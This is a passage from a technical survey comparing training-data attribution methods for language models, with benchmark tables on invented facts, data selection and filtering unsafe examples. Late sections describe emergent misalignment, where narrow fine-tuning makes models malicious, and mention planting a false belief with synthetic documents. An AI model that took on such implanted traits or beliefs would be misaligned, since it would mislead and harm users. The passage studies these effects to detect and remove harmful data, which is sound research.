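η · ∇L(q)ᵀ · P · ∇L(z)

This is nearly the same product that gradient methods rank by. The tail-patch score mainly tests whether a method can still predict the effect of a step after compressing and correcting the gradients, while BM25 uses no information about the model.

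The score is much weaker evidence about the original training. A passage that taught the model a fact early on may have almost no effect at the end, because the model has nothing left to learn from it, while a passage the model never saw can have a large effect. An extra training step on a passage can also make an answer more likely even if deleting that passage would have changed nothing, because other passages state the same fact.

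Scores also depend on how confident the model already is. A step that raises the log-odds of an answer by 0.1 increases a probability of 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent, but one of 98 per cent only to 98.2 per cent. Accordingly, TrackStar's passages had a tail-patch score of 1.42 for facts the model got wrong and 0.69 for facts it got right. Averages for different methods are therefore comparable only if they cover the same queries, as they do in the table.

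The passages that TrackStar ranked highly in C4 help explain why it did worse on retrieval. For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40 per cent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and a similar share didn't state it but matched at least part of one of the two names in the fact. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of another man called Alemayehu, who had campaigned for human rights in Ethiopia. A model could plausibly use such passages to guess an answer it doesn't know. Other results look like simple errors, such as a podcast about comics and video games for the city where Cadillac was founded.

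### Passages written by the model

Researchers can list the documents that state the short answer to a factual query, but they have no such list for a paragraph that a model writes freely. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) therefore tested attribution using only tail-patch scores and retraining. They trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. The Wikipedia model wrote sentences about a subject, and the Gutenberg model continued a sentence from a book.

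DABGO measures how training on the generated text changes the loss on training examples, which is the reverse of the usual approach. It makes two copies of the model and trains one for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. It ranks highest the training examples whose loss differs most between the copies. The reversal is reasonable because, to a first approximation, a step on the generated text changes the loss on a training example by the same amount as a step on the example changes the loss on the text.

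Berdoz and colleagues also changed the tail-patch score. They took one training step on all k examples together and measured the absolute change in the probability of the whole generated text, as a percentage of the original probability.

| Method, k = 10 | Wikipedia | Gutenberg |
|---|---|---|
| DABGO | 77.7 | 355.1 |
| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| Gecko | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| Random examples | 8.8 | 50.0 |

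TrackStar easily beat BM25 in Chang and colleagues' test but was barely better than chance in Berdoz and colleagues' test. The results are hard to compare because Berdoz and colleagues used far smaller models and left out the part of TrackStar's curvature correction that depends on the queries. Their score also treats an example as a success if it makes the text less likely. The score depends on the probability of the whole text, so small changes to each token multiply. If each of 40 tokens becomes 2 per cent more likely, the probability of the text rises by 121 per cent. This may be why even random examples changed that probability by half in the Gutenberg model.

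Berdoz and colleagues retrained the Gutenberg model without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples for each of four generated samples. The largest removal was 0.6 per cent of the training data. At all three sizes, removing DABGO's top examples raised the average loss on the samples more than removing those ranked highest by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This result supports DABGO's first place in the tail-patch test, and it doesn't depend on the finished model's gradients.

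But four samples are very few, and Berdoz and colleagues describe only one retrained model for each reduced dataset, so differences between seeds may explain some of the gaps. They also cut the books into overlapping blocks, so most of the text in a removed block remained in its neighbours unless the method had selected those blocks too. This would tend to reduce the measured effects.

### Sources to cite and causes to fix

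Park and colleagues distinguish fact tracing, which looks for a source that supports what a model wrote, from behaviour tracing, which looks for the data that caused the model to write it. Fact tracing is the right target for citation, because a reader who wants to check a claim needs a document that states it, whether or not the model learned the claim there. Searching by wording is often enough to find one. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a public tool that searches trillions of tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with a model's output while the user waits. One suggested use is fact checking. Labels showing which documents state a fact are an appropriate ground truth for such a tool, and by that standard BM25 is hard to beat when the query and the source share names.

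To correct a wrong answer, a developer needs to know what caused it. The eight-billion-parameter model in Chang and colleagues' study answered that "Présent" is in English, although the right answer was French. One of TrackStar's top passages was a web page that repeatedly stated that an entry was only available in English and various other languages. The page would be useless as a citation because it says nothing about "Présent", but many pages like it could have led the model to guess English. For 28.5 per cent of the 1,592 queries that the model got wrong, TrackStar's top ten passages included one that supported the wrong answer. Many of these answers turned out to be acceptable alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais where the dataset expected "comedian". For the genuine mistakes, labelling which passages support the answer does not show which pages a developer should delete.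 That would take a removal test, which required too much computation at this scale.

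## Fine-tuning on invented facts, where the source is known

Even if a fine-tuning document states a fact, the model may have learned that fact during pretraining instead. Researchers can rule this out by inventing the facts. They write documents about things that do not exist, fine-tune a model on them and ask it questions about their content. If the model can answer, the documents must be the source, and researchers can establish this without retraining the model.

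The argument applies to a fact's documents as a group. If 50 documents teach the same invented fact, all 50 count as correct, even if each has a leave-one-out effect near zero. Documents about other invented facts count as errors, even if they helped the model answer. The test therefore measures whether a method finds the documents that teach the fact, which may not be all the documents that influenced the answer.

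### Invented functions and routing rules

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, or CATT, to find out which properties of the training data make attribution fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with low-rank adapters on two kinds of invented facts.

A function binding links a made-up function to a fixed output. Yu and colleagues added new tokens for the functions and outputs to the model's vocabulary, so pretraining cannot have connected them. A language model then wrote documents of 109 to 170 words in seven styles, such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or a file of software tests. A document might explain that f2 returns v2 for the inputs −91 and 648. The query is "The output of f2(67) is". No document about f2 contains the phrase "the output of" or an input between 1 and 100, so the fine-tuned model has to apply the rule instead of completing a sentence it has seen.

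A routing rule sends objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, depending on one of four properties. For luggage, the deciding property is whether the item has a red strap. The documents describe suitcases, bags and satchels, while the queries are about a valise or a holdall with a combination of properties that appears in no document.

The main experiments used 50 facts, with up to 50 documents per fact, and three models per setting that differed only in the order of the training data. On functions, the models answered 89 per cent of test questions correctly with one document per fact and all of them with five or more. On routing rules, accuracy rose from 69 per cent with three documents per rule to 96 per cent with 50. Guessing between the queues would give 50 per cent, so with few documents some of the routing queries concerned rules that the model had not learned.

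### More documents per fact

For a fact with N documents, recall is the fraction of those documents that rank in the top N. The table covers the function bindings, and a random ranking would score 0.02 in every column.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
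| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gradient similarity (dot product) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Repeating a fact in more documents made it harder for TRAK and EK-FAC to find them all. Much of TRAK's sharp drop comes from compression, since in the last column the version with more dimensions still found half of the documents. Two other things changed with the number of documents per fact. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the models saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50. The pool of candidates also grew from 50 to 2,500.

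The number of facts mattered less for most methods. With ten documents per fact, gradient similarity scored between 0.12 and 0.13 whether there were 25, 50 or 100 facts. But EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100, a drop that deserves more attention than Yu and colleagues give it.

### Distractors in the form of the query

In another version of the function task, Yu and colleagues added one distractor for every fact document. Each distractor was a single line, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2", that had exactly the form of the query and the right answer but concerned a different function. TRAK's recall fell to about zero regardless of the number of documents per fact, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. BM25's recall still averaged 0.96.

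TRAK multiplies each document's score by one minus the model's average confidence on that document. This factor was 0.007 to 0.009 for the fact documents, which the models had nearly memorised, and 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which they predicted less well. A distractor therefore received roughly 20 to 30 times the weight of a fact document, and TRAK with this factor ranked a distractor first for every query.

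A distractor could affect the answer, because it teaches the model to write v2 after a sentence that begins like the query. Retraining without the distractors paired with one function would measure that effect. Ranking the distractors first still seems to be mostly an error, because they were unnecessary for the right answers and may have made them less likely. With five or more documents per fact, models trained without distractors answered every question correctly, while models trained with them averaged between 78 and 99 per cent.

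### Why confident predictions drop out of the score

The factor 1 − p, which weakened attribution in the FTRACE-TREX removal test, follows from the way a language model turns scores into probabilities. For every token j in its vocabulary, the network produces a number zⱼ, called a logit. The probability of token j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Let y be the token that actually comes next and p its probability. The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, and the negative log-odds are

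−log p = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

−log(p / (1 − p)) = −z_y + log Σⱼ≠y exp(zⱼ)

The only difference is that the sum in the second line leaves out the correct token. Differentiating with respect to each logit gives:

| Loss | Derivative for the correct token | Derivative for another token j |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −(1 − p) | pⱼ |
| Negative log-odds | −1 | pⱼ / (1 − p) |

Multiplying the bottom row by 1 − p gives the top row. By the chain rule, the same holds for the gradients with respect to the network's parameters. So for any single token the two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is scaled down when the model predicts that token confidently.

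Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the model assigns the correct one a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.015 and 0.005. The cross-entropy derivatives are −0.02, 0.015 and 0.005. The derivatives of the negative log-odds are −1, 0.75 and 0.25, fifty times as large. As the correct token's probability approaches 1, the cross-entropy derivatives vanish, while the length of the log-odds vector stays between 1 and √2.

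Using the negative log-odds instead of cross-entropy changes which tokens contribute most to a document's gradient. After many passes over the document, the model predicts the invented output almost perfectly, so under cross-entropy the token that states the fact adds almost nothing to the gradient, while words the model cannot predict add a lot. For one routing query, the highest-scoring tokens in a correct document under cross-entropy were item names, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the negative log-odds, the highest-scoring tokens were the queue names that gave the answer, and the document rose to 12th.

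The log-odds score departs from the influence formula, which uses the gradient of the training loss. It can still be useful, because gradients taken only at the end of training don't capture what the model learned from a token earlier. Using saved checkpoints, which should also help with this, helped little in CATT. With eight checkpoints, average recall on the functions was 0.21 for TracIn and 0.23 for SOURCE. The training loss fell quickly, so most of the learning may have happened before the earliest checkpoint.

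### Averaging over a whole document

A document's gradient is the average of the gradients at its tokens, so its influence score is an average of token scores. Grosse and colleagues had split influence by token to show which parts of a text mattered. Yu and colleagues used the split to change how documents are ranked. They noticed that the strongest evidence usually comes from a few tokens and that averaging mixes it with noise from the rest. They call this dilution.

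Suppose a document has 240 tokens, of which five state the fact and score 1 each, while the others' scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging all the scores puts this document about 0.02 ahead of one without the fact, which is roughly one standard deviation of the noise in that average. Averaging only the ten highest scores puts it about 0.22 ahead, which is more than four standard deviations.

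Yu and colleagues combined this selection with the log-odds gradients. With distractors and 50 documents per fact, recall for gradient similarity was 0.01 with the ordinary score, 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, 0.35 with only the log-odds, and 1.00 with both. The next table gives recall before and after both changes, averaged across the different numbers of documents per fact.

| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
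|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across all three tasks, the gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for gradient similarity. On the plain functions, most of the gain came from the loss, and the log-odds alone raised gradient similarity to 0.99. Selecting tokens mattered mainly with distractors, largely because they are shorter. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a fact document about 240, so averaging gives each distractor token about twenty times the weight. When Yu and colleagues summed the log-odds scores instead of averaging them, gradient similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.85 without token selection.

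These choices may suit only CATT, because Yu and colleagues arrived at the log-odds version of TRAK by trying variants and keeping the better one. The FTRACE-TREX removal test provides an outside check. In that test, the log-odds helped TRAK, EK-FAC and gradient similarity, but keeping only the top ten tokens changed the log-odds results by at most six points in either direction. Retraining on real facts therefore supports the change of loss, while the evidence for selecting tokens comes mostly from invented facts.

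### Real facts with swapped answers

The factual task in DATE-LM uses false versions of real facts. Jiao and colleagues chose pairs of related names and replaced the first with the second in half of the training examples that had the first as their answer. For example, they changed "Italy" to "Canada", so that an Italian cheese was described as coming from Canada. With 3,000 unrelated facts added, the training set had 5,473 examples. The queries were held-out questions that the fine-tuned model consistently answered with the swapped name. For example, it answered that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada.

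The training examples need not mention Ferrero. The examples that count as correct are other facts in which Canada has replaced Italy, so the test traces a learned substitution more than a single fact. Jiao and colleagues also ran the same methods on data from FTRACE-TREX, where the correct examples contain the queried fact. The table gives the share of correct examples found in the top 50.

| Method | Pythia-1B, swapped answers | Pythia-1B, FTRACE-TREX | Llama-3.1-8B, swapped answers | Llama-3.1-8B, FTRACE-TREX |
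|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.780 | 0.313 | 0.866 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.120 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Gradient similarity (angle) | 0.493 | 0.226 | 0.626 | 0.257 |
| Gradient similarity (dot product) | 0.466 | 0.113 | 0.226 | 0.013 |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.132 | – | – |

BM25 went from first place to last on Pythia-1B, but the change was smaller at the very top of the ranking. Its mean reciprocal rank on the swapped answers was 0.771, compared with 0.836 for gradient similarity by angle, so BM25 often ranked one correct example near the top but missed many of the others.

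The angle worked better than the dot product, by a wide margin on the larger model. Like TrackStar's scaling, the angle ignores the size of the gradients. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, also uses angles because long answers would otherwise dominate through the size of their gradients.

On Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity tied with the best gradient method, but the two gave different results in the retraining test. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten examples each method ranked highest for each name, then retrained the model. It still gave the swapped answer to 1 per cent of the queries when gradient similarity by angle had chosen the examples, compared with 20 per cent for representation similarity, 27 per cent for BM25 and 33 per cent for the dot product. As on FTRACE-TREX, some of each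 drop may come from retraining itself, but that would not explain the differences between methods.

The source is less certain in this design than in CATT, because a model can also give the swapped answer by mistake. Pythia-1B gave the swapped answer to 2.3 per cent of the test questions without training on the altered facts, and to 9.1 per cent with that training. Perhaps a quarter of the trained model's swapped answers were therefore not caused by any altered example. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 1.9 and 43.6 per cent, so the labels are more reliable for the larger model.

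### Fabricated encyclopedia articles

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, used longer documents. Three language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and ideas that do not exist, and a filter removed those whose titles seemed to be real. Each article in this collection, called FakeWiki, has five questions with answers of up to five words. Li and colleagues also had each article rewritten in three ways:

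- Paraphrases give the same facts in other words.
- Cover articles are about an unrelated topic and hide the answers in places such as a footnote or a caption.
- Anti-documents keep the topic and most of the wording but lack the facts needed to answer the questions.

They continued training nine models, each with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on these texts. They then asked the models the questions plainly and in four disguised forms. A ranking succeeds if its top ten includes the original article, a paraphrase or a cover article.

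The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over the models. The text baseline is the best of eleven methods that compare texts, chosen separately for each model and form of question. SteerFuse adds a comparison between the answer and the model's activations on each document. ScoringModel is a small network that Li and colleagues trained on answers with known sources. They used 80 per cent of the articles for training and kept the rest for the test.

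| Form of the question | Best text baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel was trained on thousands of answers whose sources were known, which someone tracing an ordinary model's output would not have. On plain questions, it did best when it used only a general text encoding of the question, answer and document, without the internal activations of the model under study. Those activations helped most when unrelated words had replaced the original ones. For SteerFuse, about 96 per cent of the improvement from combining the two signals came from the text comparison.

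FakeWiki therefore tests how well a method finds a supporting document, but gives little evidence about which documents changed the model. Li and colleagues warn against reading a high rank as proof that a document caused an answer. They tested neither gradient methods nor BM25, so their ranking of methods cannot be compared with those of CATT and DATE-LM.

The anti-documents are harder distractors than CATT's single lines, but counting any success in the top ten makes the test weaker, because a method can rank an anti-document first and still succeed if the real article is elsewhere in the ten. When only first place counted, ScoringModel succeeded on 56.2 per cent of plain questions to Llama-3.1-8B, SteerFuse on 37.6 per cent and the best text baseline on 8.5 per cent. Some anti-documents alter a fact instead of deleting it, so if the model repeated the altered version, the document it learned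 this from would count as a wrong answer.

### When a word search is enough

A common version of the weight that BM25 gives to a word found in m of M documents is

log((M − m + 0.5) / (m + 0.5))

In the largest CATT collection with distractors, a function's name occurs in 50 of 5,000 documents, so BM25 gives it a weight of about 4.6. A word found in half of the documents gets a weight of zero, and "output" is such a word if only the distractors use it. BM25 therefore gives almost no weight to the words that the distractors share with the query, and ranks documents by the one word that identifies the fact. The routing documents share the names of their properties with the query, which helps BM25 in the same way. Chang and colleagues' facts about real people and places also included distinctive names.

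The swapped answers in DATE-LM give BM25 no distinctive word to match. A question about Pietro Ferrero and a sentence about cheese share little except the answer "Canada", which also appears in true facts about Canada. Gradients can still link the two examples, because both push the model from Italy towards Canada. BM25 therefore wins when the correct documents share the query's subject and name it in the same words, but loses when researchers define the correct documents by a pattern the model learned across different subjects, or when one thing has several names.

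Weaknesses in the gradient scores have widened BM25's lead in some tests. With both of Yu and colleagues' changes, gradient similarity matched BM25 on the invented functions and slightly beat it with distractors, but the changes did not close the gap on FTRACE-TREX. Even with the log-odds, the examples removed using EK-FAC included only 27 per cent of the labelled ones, far fewer than those removed using BM25.

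### Short training and small collections

Inventing the facts makes their source known, but it also makes the setting artificial. CATT's models were fine-tuned for about 1,000 to 2,000 steps, which lowered their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark. The original Qwen3.5-4B answered 49.5 per cent of the questions correctly. After fine-tuning with ten documents per fact, the score fell to 33.9 per cent for the model trained on the routing rules, 31.5 per cent for the one trained on the functions and 19.7 per cent for the one trained on the functions with distractors. A method that works on a model changed this much by a few hundred documents might work less well when each document changes the model only slightly.

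Fifty documents is also a small number for one fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each to instil a single false claim, such as one about baking cakes. That is about 20 million tokens for one claim, while CATT's largest main collection had 627,000 tokens for 50 facts. If recall keeps falling as the number of documents grows, finding all the sources of a widely repeated claim would be much harder than CATT suggests.

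CATT's answers are a single token long. When the answer is a paragraph, the query's gradient is a sum over many tokens, most of which may be unrelated to the claim being traced. Choosing which answer tokens to attribute would then matter as much as choosing which document tokens to keep, and CATT does not test this. The best number of document tokens to keep also differed between the functions and the routing rules, and without known sources there would be no direct way to choose that number.

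None of the three benchmarks includes pretraining data among the candidates. Because the facts are invented, their source is still known, but the methods do not face the competing documents that a real search would. In a pretraining corpus, the document that taught a fact sits among many others that mention the same names, state half of the fact or make the answer easy to guess. In DATE-LM, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the true answer to 37 per cent of the test questions after training on the altered facts, so what it had learned in pretraining still competed with them. But the pretraining documents behind those true answers were not among the candidates, so the methods did not have to tell them apart from the altered examples.

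## Tests of usefulness: choosing training data and finding harmful examples

A developer who filters or buys data usually wants a better model, and correctly identifying the causes of its behavior is only a means to that end. Tests of usefulness therefore measure whether attribution scores help improve a model. Researchers rank training examples with an attribution method, keep or delete the top-ranked ones, train a model on the resulting data, and measure whether it answers more questions correctly or produces less harmful text. For comparison, they repeat this with random examples and with examples chosen by a method that needs less computation.

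The outcome of data selection depends on the accuracy of the scores, on whether the queries represent what the developer wants, and on whether examples that help individually also help together. Suppose 100 near-identical web pages would each lower the loss on a query by 0.010, but by only 0.012 together, because the model learns almost everything in them from any one page. Another 100 pages have little in common and would lower the loss by 0.004 each, or 0.4 in total. A method that estimates every individual effect perfectly would rank the near-identical pages first, and a developer who trained on the 100 top-ranked pages would get the worse model.

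### Choosing text for pretraining

For the data-selection task in DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on web text and saved it after 10,000 and 30,000 steps. They then used each attribution method to choose 100,000 texts from a pool of a million, and trained the saved models on them for 200 more steps. The queries came from LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model has to predict. They scored each method by the resulting models' average accuracy on seven other benchmarks, which cover science questions, reading and everyday reasoning.

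MATES, one of the methods in the test, trains a small BERT model to predict how much one training step on a text would change the loss on the queries. The educational classifier rates how useful a text would be for teaching, and uses neither the queries nor the model being trained. The last column gives the total compute for selection and training as a multiple of the compute for training alone.

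| Method | Accuracy from step 10,000 | Accuracy from step 30,000 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1 |
| BM25 | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11 |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13 |
| Educational classifier | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07 |

The methods beat random choice by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. Small gains are expected, since 200 steps are only 2 per cent of the earlier model's total training. Rerunning a method with another seed changed the average by no more than 0.1 points, so all the methods probably helped. The 0.03-point gap between MATES and the classifier at the earlier checkpoint is too small to distinguish from seed variation, but the classifier's lead at the later checkpoint looks real.

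Better estimates would not have closed that gap. Jiao and colleagues also selected texts by the actual change in LAMBADA performance after training on each one, which is the quantity that MATES predicts. Accuracy from step 30,000 rose from 50.13 to 50.36, still below the classifier's 50.63. Choosing the texts that helped most with LAMBADA at that point in training was therefore less useful for these seven benchmarks than choosing texts by general quality. The individual benchmark results fit this explanation. The classifier did best on the science exams, while selection by actual effect did best on HellaSwag, where the model must choose a plausible continuation of a passage, much as in LAMBADA.

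To avoid filling the selection with similar texts, Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores. They picked the texts with the highest values of

sᵢ + T · gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the normalised score of text i, uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and T is the temperature. A text whose score is 1 higher than another's is exp(1/T) times as likely to come first. That is about 22,000 times at a temperature of 0.1 and 1.6 times at a temperature of 2.

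Whether an attribution method did better or worse than random choice could depend on the temperature. Attribution methods also needed more noise at step 10,000 than at step 30,000. The table shows each attribution method at the best of four temperatures, which gives it an advantage over random choice, which has no temperature to tune. Someone selecting data for a single expensive run could not try four temperatures and keep the best.

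### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

Jiao and colleagues also selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them with low-rank adapters. They did this separately for MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), using a few examples of the target task as queries.

LESS compares gradients by angle, as gradient similarity does here, but first rescales them using the gradient sizes recorded by the optimiser. RDS+ is a version of representation similarity that uses a weighted average of the activations at all tokens rather than the activations at the last token alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

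| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, range of three runs | 59.4–60.9 | 59.1–60.1 | 65.3–66.3 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

RDS+ beat the best random run on MMLU and BBH, but no method beat the best random run on GSM8K by more than 0.1 points. Gradient similarity scored below the worst random run on two of the three targets, though it took almost twice as much compute as RDS+. Jiao and colleagues used gradients from one checkpoint for LESS, whereas its developers used three, so the original version might have done better. The random runs also differed by up to 1.5 points, more than most of the gaps between methods.

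### Finding unsafe examples

In DATE-LM's filtering task, Jiao and colleagues mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned models on the result. The unsafe examples came from ToxicChat, XSTest-response or JailbreakBench, three collections of harmful requests and answers. Another 10 to 30 examples from the same collection served as queries.

The grade is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average of the precision at each unsafe example's rank. If the only two unsafe examples rank first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. A random ranking would score about 0.01 on this task.

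Jiao and colleagues then made the task harder by adding 66 to 121 safe refusals, in which the user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. Developers include such examples to make models safer, so a filter should keep them. The table gives averages over the three collections. The attribution methods and representation similarity use Llama-3.1-8B, and the last three rows are ready-made safety classifiers.

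| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity (angle) | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient similarity (dot product) | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.269 | 0.253 |

Representation similarity seems to have found harmful topics more than harmful answers. On ToxicChat, a method that ranked all 97 unsafe examples and all 66 refusals at the top, in random order, would have a precision of 97/163, or 0.60, and representation similarity scored 0.602. On the other two collections, it scored higher than such a random ordering would, so it partly distinguished harmful answers from refusals there.

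Scores also varied widely between collections, which the averages don't show. Without refusals, every gradient method on the two one-billion-parameter models scored at least 0.999 on JailbreakBench, but none scored above 0.39 on ToxicChat. Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC on the larger model. On the two small models, it averaged about 0.6 without refusals and about 0.3 with them.

Changing the query had an even greater effect. When Jiao and colleagues used the small Pythia model's own unsafe answers as queries instead of examples from the collection, LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-response and from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench, both no better than chance. The high scores in this task came from queries that were already clean examples of the kind of data being sought, whereas developers who investigate an incident start from an answer their model gave.

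### Retraining without the flagged examples

Finding an unsafe example does not show that it made the model less safe, so Jiao and colleagues removed each method's 30 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned again, without adding the safe refusals. GPT-4o graded the new models' answers to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that received the worst grade.

| Fine-tuning data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
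|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Without 30 chosen by LESS | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Without 30 chosen by Wildguard | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Without 30 chosen by representation similarity | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Without any unsafe examples | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

LESS was much worse than Wildguard and representation similarity at finding unsafe examples for this model, yet removing the examples it chose produced a safer model than removing those chosen by either other method, on every collection. The same was true of both smaller models, so LESS gave the safest model in all nine comparisons. One plausible reason is that some unsafe examples affect the model's behaviour more than others. Wildguard ranks examples by how harmful their text is, whereas LESS prioritises those whose gradients would push the model towards harmful answers.

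Individual differences in the table are unreliable. The model retrained without the 30 examples LESS chose gave fewer harmful answers on ToxicChat than the model that had seen no unsafe examples at all. Either LESS also removed ordinary conversations that weakened safety, or much of the gap is due to chance. The XSTest percentages are all multiples of two, which would fit a test of ten prompts with five answers each. In that case, a single prompt could change the result by ten percentage points. Jiao and colleagues also don't report results for a model retrained without 30 random examples. The consistency across nine comparisons is better evidence for LESS than the size of any one gap.

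### Three explanations for failure

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly on most of them. The researchers gave three reasons. Approximating the inverse curvature introduces unavoidable errors at this scale. Fine-tuning may not have converged, although the formula assumes that it has. The problem they consider most fundamental is that a change in the parameters need not correspond to a change in the model's behavior.

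Removing the sentences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly lowered accuracy on grammar, so it is unlikely that curvature errors or incomplete convergence always make the scores useless. The third objection is harder to dismiss, although influence functions do predict a change in a measurement and not only in the parameters. That measurement is usually the log probability of one particular answer, while a developer may care about a general tendency, such as giving dangerous advice, that can appear in thousands of different wordings.

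### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses such questions by replacing the query's loss in the influence formula with the strength of a trait, such as malice or flattery. The trait corresponds to a direction v in the model's activations, and its strength on query q is f(q) = v · a(q), where a(q) is the activations in one layer. A training example that teaches the trait then has a negative value, because removing it would weaken the trait.

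Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless, so they had labels, but they used retraining as the main ground truth. They removed the examples with the most or the least influence, fine-tuned again, and had a language model grade the new model's answers for the trait on a scale from 0 to 100.

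Removing the most influential examples lowered the trait substantially, and the trait-based scores did better than ordinary influence functions for both models and both traits. Training only on the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model more malicious than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, Qwen's malice score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected part. This difference could not have been found from the labels, because all the bad examples are labelled the same.

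These results partly answer Li and colleagues, because even ordinary influence functions found data whose removal changed the behaviour of a seven-billion-parameter model. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found only weak effects when they deleted examples to change how often models declined to answer. But Kowal and colleagues had an easier task, because half of their examples were harmful, compared with less than 1 per cent in DATE-LM, and the behaviour came from the fine-tuning data.

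They also derived two much faster scores by dropping the curvature and most of the gradient calculation. If x is a training prompt, y its answer in the training data and y′ the answer that the model would have given before fine-tuning, the scores are

vector filter: v · a(x, y)

projection difference: v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The projection difference accounts for what the model already does, because training on an answer it would have given anyway should change little. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 seconds with the projection difference and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time to compute the curvature.

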